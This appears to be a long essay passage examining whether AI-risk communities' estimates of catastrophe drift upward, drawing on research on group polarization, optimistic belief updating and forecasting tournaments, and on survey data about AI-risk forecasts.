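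Yudkowsky offered the idea to explain why, in his view, cults often come back stronger after a failed prophecy. His main source was *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by three psychologists about a flying-saucer group whose members expected a great flood. Recent historical work has undermined this source. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and its members soon gave up the belief. He also cites later studies of other groups, most of which did not find the increased conviction the book described. He thinks historians have overestimated how often cults survive a failed prophecy, partly because surviving cults are easier to study than defunct ones.

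The person who shared Kelly's paper on LessWrong, in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, pointed out that it affected Yudkowsky's essay. A commenter there who had read neither the book nor the archives suspected Kelly of somewhat overstating his case. If Kelly is right, Yudkowsky was explaining something that rarely happens. A group's average still rises when the members with the lowest estimates leave, but the essay gives little reason to think that those who remain become more fervent.

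Departures can also make a group more moderate, if its most extreme members are the ones who leave. One commenter on the essay recalled Anders Sandberg joking that modern Swedes are so nice because the fiercest Vikings left. Among the five hypothetical members, if the two with the highest estimates burned out and quit, the average would fall from 30% to 20%. To apply the idea to an AI risk group, we would have to know who leaves.

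Yudkowsky advised tolerating dissenters for longer than seems justified, because he thought a well-known and articulate contrarian makes milder disagreement look less strange. A commenter wondered whether a lone contrarian would instead discourage milder disagreement, by giving everyone an example of what not to become, and proposed keeping several. Following the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, Yudkowsky also allowed that specialists may make progress only once they stop explaining themselves to outsiders, and he thought technical forums had to exclude some people to get any work done. A group that loses its critics may therefore become more productive but less able to find out that it is wrong.

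### Group polarization

Psychologists have studied groups in which nobody leaves. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes a classic design by Moscovici and Zavalloni. Participants rated their opinions alone, discussed them until they agreed on a group position, and then rated them alone again. Discussion moved opinions further in the direction the group had initially favoured. Researchers call this group polarization, and Sunstein (1999) describes it as "a striking empirical regularity" in *The Law of Group Polarization*.

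Discussion can make a group either more or less cautious. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) recounts that early experimenters thought discussion made people bolder, because American groups became more willing to take risks. But Taiwanese groups became more cautious on many of the same questions, and American groups did too on a few, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. The best predictor of the direction was the group's median opinion before discussion. In one Colorado experiment, liberals in Boulder moved left and conservatives in Colorado Springs moved right.

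If p(doom) behaves like these opinions, talking would make members of a worried group more worried and members of an unworried group less worried. It is unclear which way a group whose estimate is 30% would move, because 30% is below even odds but far above what many outsiders believe, and the experiments don't show which comparison would matter.

Polarization isn't necessarily a mistake either. Suppose three people start at 10% and each finds a different alarming result that multiplies the odds by 1.5. Each goes to 14%. When they meet and share their results, they should multiply the original odds by 1.5 three times, which gives 27%. Every member is now more worried than any of them was before the meeting, and they are right to be, because each has learned of two more alarming results.

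If all three had read the same paper, they should have stayed at 14%. Glaeser and Sunstein think people often fail to make this correction. They call such people "Credulous Bayesians", who treat other people's opinions as independent and unbiased even when those people share a source, form an unrepresentative group, want approval or intend to mislead. In their model, a larger group of Credulous Bayesians can be less accurate than a smaller one, because each extra member adds another opinion for the others to misuse. *A potential problem with group epistemics* illustrates the same error with a character called Alice, who judges whether a claim about AGI is true by counting other people's beliefs without allowing for the evidence they share with her.

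Good reasoning by individuals may not be enough to keep a group accurate. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) simulates people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose between two options. The group becomes less accurate when members talk mostly to people like themselves and can take in a lot of information, apparently because their beliefs become too similar for their errors to cancel. A busy forum where like-minded people read the same posts seems close to these conditions.

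Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, gives two main explanations for polarization. People want to protect their reputation and self-image, and a group that leans one way has a limited pool of arguments, most of which favour that side. He expects larger shifts among people who share a salient identity and meet regularly without hearing competing views. An excerpt from 2019, *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, adds that polarization can grow stronger as members who dislike the group's direction leave. Their departure would change the group's average and also remove their arguments from the discussion.

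Reading only some of the arguments can move a group's estimate as much as discounting some of them. If a team reads ten alarming papers but only five of the ten reassuring ones, and gives each full weight, its members could truthfully say they hadn't discounted any paper. Their estimate would still rise from 10% to 46%, the same as if they had read all twenty and given the reassuring ones half weight.

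### What limits the drift

The stronger the evidence, the more heavily a group must discount reassuring items before its estimate drifts away from the truth. If items are right 90% of the time, r is 9, and the group would have to give reassuring items less than a ninth of their full weight. A single strong result can also undo much of the drift. If the team at 46% saw a reassuring finding with a likelihood ratio of 20 and gave it half weight, its estimate would fall to about 16%. If the team had decided in advance that no such finding could count, its estimate would not fall at all.

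Outside readers can help if they bring arguments the group hasn't heard. Sunstein notes that groups convened by the political scientist James Fishkin do not systematically polarize, and credits the materials that participants receive on each issue. Ana's team could ask people with no stake to read the same twenty papers. If those readers reached 10% and the team 46%, the team would have to explain the difference. The outside readers might have their own biases, and the exercise would be pointless if the team attributed their answer to wishful thinking.

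Some organisations try to get the same benefit from their own members. Carl Shulman, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, pointed to American intelligence agencies, which had stopped pushing analysts to agree and had set up "red teams" to look for weaknesses in a 2007 report on Iran's nuclear programme.

Whether fair-minded members correct a biased group depends partly on how many of them there are. In a variant of Bohren and Hauser's model, some people interpret their own signals accurately but don't realise that others interpret theirs with a bias. If there are enough badly biased people, the accurate ones become just as wrong, because they take the biased people's actions at face value. A large number of accurate people can lead even severely biased ones to the right choice.

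A member who knows which papers the group read and how it weighed them can reverse the error. In the first example, the team gave ten reassuring papers half weight, so the member would divide the final odds by 1.5⁵ to recover the original 10%. The member needs those details because a team that gave every paper full weight, and found five more alarming papers than reassuring ones, would also have gone from 10% to 46%.

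## What psychology shows about hopeful and fearful beliefs

Ana's team would be right to discount reassuring reports if enough people gave such reports regardless of the facts. Nobody has counted how many people do this about AI, so the case for suspicion relies heavily on a claim about human nature. If people tend to shift their beliefs towards what comforts them, Ana's colleague could presume that Ana had done so without knowing anything else about her. Psychologists have tested this claim many times, and they still disagree about what the tests show.

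### Good news about one's own future

In the best-known experiment, reported in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 volunteers aged 19 to 27 how likely they were to suffer each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, the volunteers saw the average probability for people in similar circumstances, and in a second session they estimated every risk again. In the paper's illustration, the average risk of cancer is 30%. A volunteer who first said 40% receives good news and lowers the estimate to 31%, while one who first said 10% receives bad news and raises it only to 14%.

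Fifteen of the 19 volunteers revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. The average difference was about as large as its standard deviation across volunteers, which is a big effect for psychology, though the sample was small. Sharot and colleagues also measured how closely each revision followed the size of the original error. Roughly speaking, an error ten points larger led to a revision about seven points larger after good news, but only about three points larger after bad.

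The volunteers remembered both kinds of figure equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. On half the trials they estimated the chance that the misfortune would not happen, which let the researchers rule out the explanation that people simply treat high and low numbers differently. The volunteers did the task in a brain scanner, and in those with the most optimistic temperaments, activity in one frontal region tracked the size of unwelcome errors less closely. That may help explain how a bias works, but the evidence that one exists has to come from the estimates.

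### A statistical objection

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the pattern is an artefact of the task. They compared people's revisions with what Bayes' rule requires, and found no evidence of optimistic updating in their analyses of five experiments. They acknowledged that each of their methods had important weaknesses, because nobody had yet devised a robust test.

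One difficulty is that the volunteers estimate their own risk but learn about the average person's. Suppose a man thinks that 40% of people like him will be burgled, but puts his own risk at 25% because he lives on the fifth floor. He therefore puts his odds at half the average person's. He then learns that the true average is 30%, which is odds of 0.429. Half of that is 0.214, so his estimate of his own risk should fall to about 18%. The experimenter compares the 30% with his first answer of 25%, records it as bad news, and expects his estimate to rise. When it falls by seven points, he seems to be rejecting an unwelcome fact, although he has reasoned correctly.

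Shah and colleagues found that people responded most when a pleasant event turned out to be less likely than they thought. If people favour good news, they should respond most when it turns out to be likelier. According to Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*, a crucial prediction of Shah and colleagues' argument is that people will seem pessimistic about rare pleasant events for the same reason that they seem optimistic about rare unpleasant ones. A task that favours downward revisions would produce both results, since a lower number is good news about cancer and bad news about winning a prize.

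Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that these problems could arise but did not explain the bias. Two earlier studies had asked people about the average risk as well as their own, so cases like the fifth-floor resident's could be classified correctly, and the bias remained. Garrett and Sharot also reanalysed the answers of 32 people and found that revisions were closer to Bayes' rule after good news than after bad.

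Garrett and Sharot thought the critics had chosen unrealistic figures for a simulation in which perfectly rational people appeared biased. The critics had given 93% of their 52 imaginary people lower odds of misfortune than the average person. The false bias disappears if people's odds are about average, and in the data they reanalysed, people's own odds averaged 1.12 times the odds they gave the average person.

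Garrett and Sharot blamed the critics' result for pleasant events on their choice of events, most of which were fairly rare. Suppose the true figure is 30% on a scale from 0 to 100. People can overestimate it by up to 70 points but underestimate it by at most 30. If they first guess at random and then move halfway to the truth, their downward revisions will average 17.5 points and their upward ones 7.5, even though their wishes play no part. Garrett and Sharot simulated a thousand experiments using the critics' lists of events, and a false bias appeared in every one. When they used events whose probabilities centred on the middle of the scale, the bias appeared in about 5% of experiments, as expected by chance.

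For their experiment, Garrett and Sharot asked 227 Americans in their twenties which of 100 everyday events, such as discovering a new song or arguing with a relative, had happened to them in the past four weeks. A second group of 142 estimated the chance of 54 of these events happening to them in the next four weeks, saw how common the events had been in the first group, and estimated again. For unpleasant events, the average revision was 10.7 percentage points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, it was 8.7 after good news and 7.8 after bad. The second group originally had 200 people, but Garrett and Sharot excluded 56 before the analysis because their answers to a questionnaire suggested possible depression. A less selected group might therefore show a smaller bias.

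### Events nobody minds

If wishes cause the difference, it should vanish for events that people don't care about. *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total. People's revisions still seemed biased, and the results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways the researchers could not interpret. Since people have no motive to believe that a neutral event will or won't happen, they concluded that flaws in the method might also explain the supposed optimism about cancer and burglary.

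Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, disputed this too. They pointed out that the published total left out a fourth experiment with 200 people. When they added it and compared four methods from the supplementary analysis, three gave no statistically significant difference, though their p-values of 0.06 or 0.07 were close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

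They also asked 100 new people about 39 mostly everyday events, such as buying laundry detergent, and analysed only those that each person rated neutral. Their main analysis showed no difference between upward and downward revisions. But when they applied three of Burton's other methods to the same answers, two showed significantly stronger upward updating and one gave a significant result in the direction that Burton had reported. As Garrett and Sharot say, the experiment counts against a consistent bias towards lower numbers. But it also supports Burton and colleagues' point that the apparent direction of a bias can depend on how researchers analyse the answers, which matters more for Ana.

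Each side in this dispute has mostly tested its own theory. *Discover* suggested that they run an experiment together, using a design both accept beforehand. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* starts from the doubts that Shah and colleagues raised and compares people's revisions with Bayes' rule. It reports widespread conservatism, which means people revise their beliefs less than the rule requires. If so, someone who has changed their mind in either direction is more likely to have moved too little than too far.

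### Dangers people share

An AI catastrophe would affect everyone, unlike a personal risk such as burglary. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) tested whether people favour good news about risks to the population as well as about risks to themselves. People revised their beliefs unevenly in both cases, but their prior beliefs could explain this for population risks. Only optimism about oneself held up under different definitions of good news. This limit on the bias deserves more weight than a similar finding from critics would, because Garrett and Sharot are two of the leading defenders of the bias.

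P(doom) doesn't fit neatly into either category. Ana is estimating a risk to humanity, but she would die in the catastrophe too. She can't tell herself that it will happen only to other people, as people can with cancer, and that may remove much of the bias.

Climate change is a closer comparison. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel examined how people revised their beliefs after seeing climate forecasts. People changed their beliefs more after good news, but the effect was small, and a second, smaller study did not find it. Those who favoured good news in the first study also behaved in less environmentally friendly ways four weeks later, but the smaller study did not find that link either. Kube and colleagues think the effect may be detectable only in large samples. Ana's colleague could infer almost nothing about one person from an effect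 that small.

### Waiting for the strip to turn green

The experiments on updating measure what people end up believing, but hope may also affect how long they look for evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). The psychologist Dan Gilbert described one of their experiments in a newspaper column, which appears in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some were told that green meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they were ill. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. The people who hoped for green waited longer before they gave up.

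This is good evidence for the fault Yudkowsky called motivated stopping, and for its opposite, motivated continuation. People who feared green accepted the unchanged strip quickly, while people who hoped for green gave it more time. But a single trial with a paper strip can't show how often either happens among people who have spent years on a subject, and waiting longer doesn't mean that anyone reached a false conclusion.

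Extra scrutiny of bad news can also be sensible. Suppose 1% of people have a deficiency, and a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of people without it. Someone who tests positive has only about a 17% chance of having the deficiency, so even a person with no preference about the result would want a second test. A negative result doesn't need repeating, because the test misses no cases. To identify a bias, researchers therefore have to separate the effect of a result being unwelcome from the effect of its being surprising. If Ana examined Ben's experiments more critically than her own because they contradicted a large body of earlier work, she may have had a good reason.

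In another of the experiments, people judged a student from information on a series of cards. According to Gilbert's account in Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards to find something nice to say about him, while people who disliked him stopped after a few. Neither group had anything to fear from the answer, so preferences other than a wish for comfort can also shorten a search for evidence. A safety researcher who dislikes AI companies might likewise accept the first report that a company's safeguards had failed, but ask for much more evidence before believing that they worked.

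### The attractions of gloom

Negative judgments can also make the people who give them seem clever. For "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile edited book reviews from the *New York Times* into positive and negative versions and asked people to rate the reviewers, according to Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023). They judged the negative reviewer to be more intelligent and competent but also less likeable, according to the abstract reproduced in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*. Progress Focused also discusses an earlier article, in which people gave harsher ratings when they believed their audience had a higher status than they did.

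Ben might therefore gain some respect by announcing a higher estimate in front of senior colleagues, even if they liked him less. But a book review judges somebody's work, whereas a p(doom) is a forecast, so Ana could look just as brilliant by harshly criticising Ben's experiments and concluding that the danger was small. Amabile's finding suggests that a community may over-reward criticism, but whether that raises or lowers its estimates depends on which papers its members like to criticise. It also doesn't show that the reviewers, or the people who admired them, came to believe anything false.

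Pessimism can protect people's feelings as well as their reputations. Psychologists use the term "bracing" for lowering one's expectations as news approaches, which can soften a disappointment. James Shepperd and colleagues reported in 1996 that students overestimated their exam marks a month beforehand but underestimated them in the last moments before receiving them. Bracing explains pessimism about research setbacks better than pessimism about AI catastrophe, because nobody would survive a catastrophe to benefit from having expected it. Someone who has watched five promising methods fail may predict that the sixth will fail too, partly to avoid getting their hopes up.

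Bracing also seems to depend on when the news will come. If bracing affects AI forecasts at all, we would expect estimates to rise just before an important test result and fall back afterwards, even if the result was about what people had predicted. Researchers could check for this pattern by asking a group the same question every week.

In the 1980s, Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described a related habit they called defensive pessimism. Some people who usually do well at a task still expect to do badly next time, and think through everything that could go wrong. This helps them turn anxiety into preparation. The habit is excellent for someone whose job is to find weaknesses in a safety plan. It becomes a problem if a colleague treats the expectation as a forecast, since its purpose is to get the person to prepare. Ben might sincerely say 40% because that number keeps him working, and never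 ask himself what odds he would accept in a bet.

### Are sad people more accurate?

People who admire Ben for facing facts may also assume that gloomy people see the world more clearly, an idea psychologists call depressive realism. It goes back to experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button and then judged how much control they had over a light. Students with signs of depression judged their control fairly accurately, while the others sometimes thought they had control when they had none.

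*Sadder ≠ Wiser*, a 2022 paper by Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues, repeated the test with online workers and students. It found no relation between symptoms of depression and either the illusion of control or overconfidence. This removes most of the reason for treating a gloomy outlook as a sign of accuracy, though one failed replication doesn't refute every version of the idea.

Depression seems to be associated with a difference in how people revise estimates of their own risks. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022) found that healthy people revised their estimates for unpleasant events more after good news than after bad news, while people with depression revised theirs by similar amounts after both. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.18. The results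 for pleasant events were inconclusive. One of the researchers was Punit Shah, who led the statistical criticism of the updating experiments, so the finding doesn't come only from people convinced that the optimistic bias exists.

Equal revisions can still be inaccurate, however. Someone who ignored all news would treat good and bad news alike and learn nothing. The two groups may also have started from different estimates, and the dispute about rare events showed how much a starting estimate can affect how far a person is able to revise it.

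### From cancer to catastrophe

Most people in these experiments were students or members of the public who gave private answers about their own lives, and no one's career depended on their answers. The experimenters also gave them the relevant statistic. Ana has to decide for herself what experiments on present-day AI systems imply about future ones, which leaves more room for her wishes to affect her estimate. But she also has to defend that estimate to colleagues who will look for mistakes, and her reputation or job may give her reasons to prefer a higher number. None of the psychology experiments measured how these pressures combine.

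Researchers who think the bias is real believe that people revise most accurately after good news, and that their larger error is revising too little after bad news. In the paper's illustration, where the average was 30%, the volunteer who went from 40% to 31% ended up nearly right, and the one who went from 10% to 14% was still far off. If the bias does carry over to p(doom), the people most likely to be fooling themselves are those who saw alarming evidence and hardly changed their estimates. Some of them have never announced a revision, so a colleague who questions only revisions will miss them.

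Ana could still have made that mistake on her way to 15%. If she had read Ben's alarming experiments as well as her own reassuring ones, and the two sets were equally strong, a fair reading would have left her at 40%. On average, the volunteers in the 2011 experiment gave bad news a little under half the influence of good news (0.33 against 0.72). If Ana had weighted the two sets in that proportion, giving full weight to the reassuring one, she would have ended up at about 24%. With the much smaller gap that Garrett and Sharot found for pleasant everyday events, she would have ended up at about 37%. These figures are rough, because an experiment on percentages of personal risk doesn't measure weights in log odds, but they suggest that a bias of the average size in either experiment would not take her all the way to 15% if the evidence was evenly balanced.

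One may therefore presume a modest chance that a stranger who has lowered their p(doom) gave some alarming evidence too little weight. That justifies asking which alarming results they read and why those results didn't change their mind. But it doesn't justify presuming that the revision is wrong or that the person is avoiding the truth, since most people in the best-known experiment favoured good news and many of their downward revisions still brought them closer to the right figure. Once Ana has told her colleague how she weighed Ben's experiments, her explanation is far better evidence about her reasoning than an average from strangers estimating their chances of being robbed.

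## What the record of estimates shows

Anyone who suspects that the field's estimates have drifted upwards has to examine the estimates themselves, because it isn't possible to ask everyone in the field how they weighed ten years of reading, the way Ana's colleague can ask her.

A community's p(doom) can rise because its members discount good news or because they are learning from the evidence, and the two causes should leave different patterns. If members discount good news, their p(doom) should rise while that of well-informed outsiders who see the same evidence stays roughly the same. Their revisions should go up so regularly that an onlooker could predict the next one, and events should usually turn out less alarming than their short-term forecasts. If members are learning, outsiders' estimates should rise too, the community's next revision should be hard to predict, and its short-term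 forecasts should sometimes be too alarming and sometimes not alarming enough.

Counting upward and downward revisions isn't enough to test whether revisions are predictable. Someone who uses evidence properly can't expect their estimate to rise on average, because they should then have raised it already. So

current estimate = (chance of a rise × estimate after a rise) + (chance of a fall × estimate after a fall).

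Suppose Ben's estimate is 40%, and he thinks a new study has an 80% chance of raising it to 45% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 20%. The average is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20%, which is 40%, so he has no bias. Yet four out of five such studies would raise his estimate. To detect drift, an onlooker would have to consider the size of the revisions as well as their number.

Slow learning can also look like drift. If the evidence supports 40% and someone at 10% closes half the remaining gap each year, they will move to 25%, then about 33%, then 36%. Anyone who knew the evidence could have predicted all three rises, but each one brings the person closer to 40%. If a community's estimates rise while outsiders' estimates stay the same, the outsiders may be the ones ignoring evidence.

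### Specialists and superforecasters

The most thorough comparison of insiders with informed outsiders is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of Tetlock's figures for superforecasters and AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The organisers recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics.

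The superforecasters and specialists first made their own forecasts, then discussed them online within their own groups. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute also rewarded participants for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Even so, the two groups' median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about ten.

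The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up with a smaller project in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger tried to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much towards the other. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers looked for short-term questions whose answers might change people's minds, and estimated that one of the best would narrow the gap by only about one point on average.

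The worried participants did not become more worried during these discussions, though one might expect them to if they overreact to alarming arguments. But a few weeks may be too short to reveal a drift that builds up over years, and the project can't show how the gap arose. The worried participants may have drifted before they joined, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to enter the field. The sceptics may also have underweighted alarming evidence for just as long.

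The two groups were closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. So the sceptics considered an AI disaster plausible. Much of the disagreement was about the chance of a disaster this century, and about the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

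### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results, including those for four questions about AI. Three concern tests of language models: MATH (competition-style mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils at which AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

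| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. People who fear AI generally find faster progress more alarming, so if the specialists' estimates had drifted towards alarm, they should have overestimated progress rather than underestimated it.

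The specialists did better than the superforecasters, but the four outcomes together may be little stronger as evidence than a single one, which would favour the specialists by between 2 and 4 to 1. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so somebody who guessed that correctly would have done well on all of them. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups' probabilities would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1.

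The specialists' advantage also disappears outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual figure was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the specialists' median was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32, and the actual amount was 0.01. Specialists expected faster change than superforecasters both in AI and in these technologies, but were more accurate only in AI. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it. If so, AI specialists might have scored well in 2025 because they usually overestimate progress and it happened to be unusually fast in that period.

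The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the existing trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, neither group's record is good enough that the other should defer to its forecasts for the end of the century.

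The tournament tests the accusation against AI risk communities only indirectly. Not all of the specialists belonged to those communities, and they made their forecasts in 2022, before many new people joined the debate because of ChatGPT.

### What repeated surveys can and can't show

A better test would put the same question to the same people every year. The closest to this for AI researchers is a survey that AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After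 a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent among the AI researchers surveyed gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of human-level AI would be extremely bad. That estimate stayed the same even though ChatGPT came out between the surveys and the researchers became more optimistic about the speed of progress. In 2023 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than they had forecast in 2022. Most of them work on AI without specialising in its dangers, so they are reasonable examples of informed outsiders.

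This fits half of what drift predicts, that outsiders' estimates stay the same. The support is weak even for that half, because 5% is a convenient round number and many people could have become somewhat more worried and still answered 5%. Superforecasters' estimates give similarly weak support. Their median in the tournament was 0.38%, and a different group of superforecasters in a 2025 study gave 0.15% for roughly the same outcome.

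The low response rate makes the level of these figures less reliable than the trend. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and about 15% replied. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he was invited but declined after reading the questions, because many were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer". If people like Dietterich stayed away in equal numbers each time, the estimates would be too high in every round, but the change between rounds would still be informative.

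Small changes in a question's wording can affect estimates as much as the evidence does. When AI Impacts asked specifically about people losing control of AI, the median estimate was 10%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Those estimates are higher than 5%, but the examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a bad enough computer virus could cause the second without threatening humanity.

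Any rise should show in the insiders' own estimates. In 2021 Bensinger surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 answered, including five MIRI researchers, according to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. He asked about two ways the future might lose most of its value, and *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* gives the median answers. Another team surveyed researchers in much the same field at about the same time. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit for leaders of the field asked attendees a question, and 59 agreed to share their answers.

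| Year | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI issues | A drastically worse future because people did too little technical safety research | 20% |
| 2021 | The same 44 people | A drastically worse future because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended | 30% |
| 2021 | Researchers surveyed by the other team | An existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% |
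| 2026 | 59 people at the summit | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The 10%, 25% and 30% estimates can't show whether insiders became more or less gloomy, because the questions and the people were different, and the summit's organisers chose whom to invite. Comparing the 10% with the 25% would suggest that insiders became gloomier, while starting from the 30% would suggest the reverse. One commenter objected that the invitations had gone mainly to people from a single intellectual cluster, who had been given influential members' memos to read.

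LessWrong users have answered community surveys since 2009, but the surveys are an imperfect record of their estimates. The number of respondents fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 186 in 2022, then rose to 558 in 2023, and nearly two-thirds of the 2023 respondents had never taken part before. Nobody can calculate a response rate, because anyone who saw a link could fill in the form. The question nearest to p(doom) is about a catastrophe from any cause that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The median answer in 2023 was 65%, but the question's heading implied the probability of the catastrophe while its description implied the probability of avoiding it, so some respondents may have answered backwards.

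The LessWrong surveys are more informative about dates. The median year respondents gave for the singularity, roughly the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction, was earlier in the 2022 survey than the 25th-percentile year in the 2016 survey. AI researchers also moved their dates earlier, though over a different period. The community and these outsiders moved in the same direction, which suggests that they were responding to the same events.

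Groups can also differ widely at a single moment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, three times the mean among AI researchers. The two groups answered slightly different questions, and people who come to such an event are likely to be worried already. Estimates from prominent individuals are also hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave extinction a more than 10% chance within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave it about 50%, with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave it 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Without their earlier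 answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether any of the three changed their estimate.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts knew few of the central ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about them were the least worried. As with the comparison of newcomers and veterans, a one-time survey can't show whether learning the ideas made people worried or people who were already worried were more likely to learn them.

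### Dates that moved both ways

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ from p(doom), since a person can expect it sooner without thinking it more dangerous. At the 2026 summit, people who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation between arrival date and risk estimate was only −0.25, so dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Date forecasts have the advantage that well-known forecasters have published them repeatedly and explained each change.

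The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, AI agents take over coding and AI research in 2027, and in one ending they destroy humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because "it would be annoying to change" and because he still thought it was the most likely single year.

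In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model's central date was May 2031, though Kokotajlo's own median was late 2029.

Journalists treated this as a retreat. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described Kokotajlo and his colleagues as "backpedaling". The Romanian site HotNews.ro, drawing on a report in *The Guardian*, wrote in *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) that he had changed his mind. Isshiki (2026), a Japanese technology editor, recalled in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the original scenario had seemed close to fortune-telling, and recommended the new version as a thought experiment rather than a settled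 forecast. None of the three suggested that Kokotajlo had moved the date to comfort himself, and if anything, he lost credibility for having been too alarming before.

The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median. If someone gives a 25% chance to 2027, 20% to 2028 and 15% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 40% over later years, their most likely year is 2027 but their median is 2029. A reporter who compared the two would find a two-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

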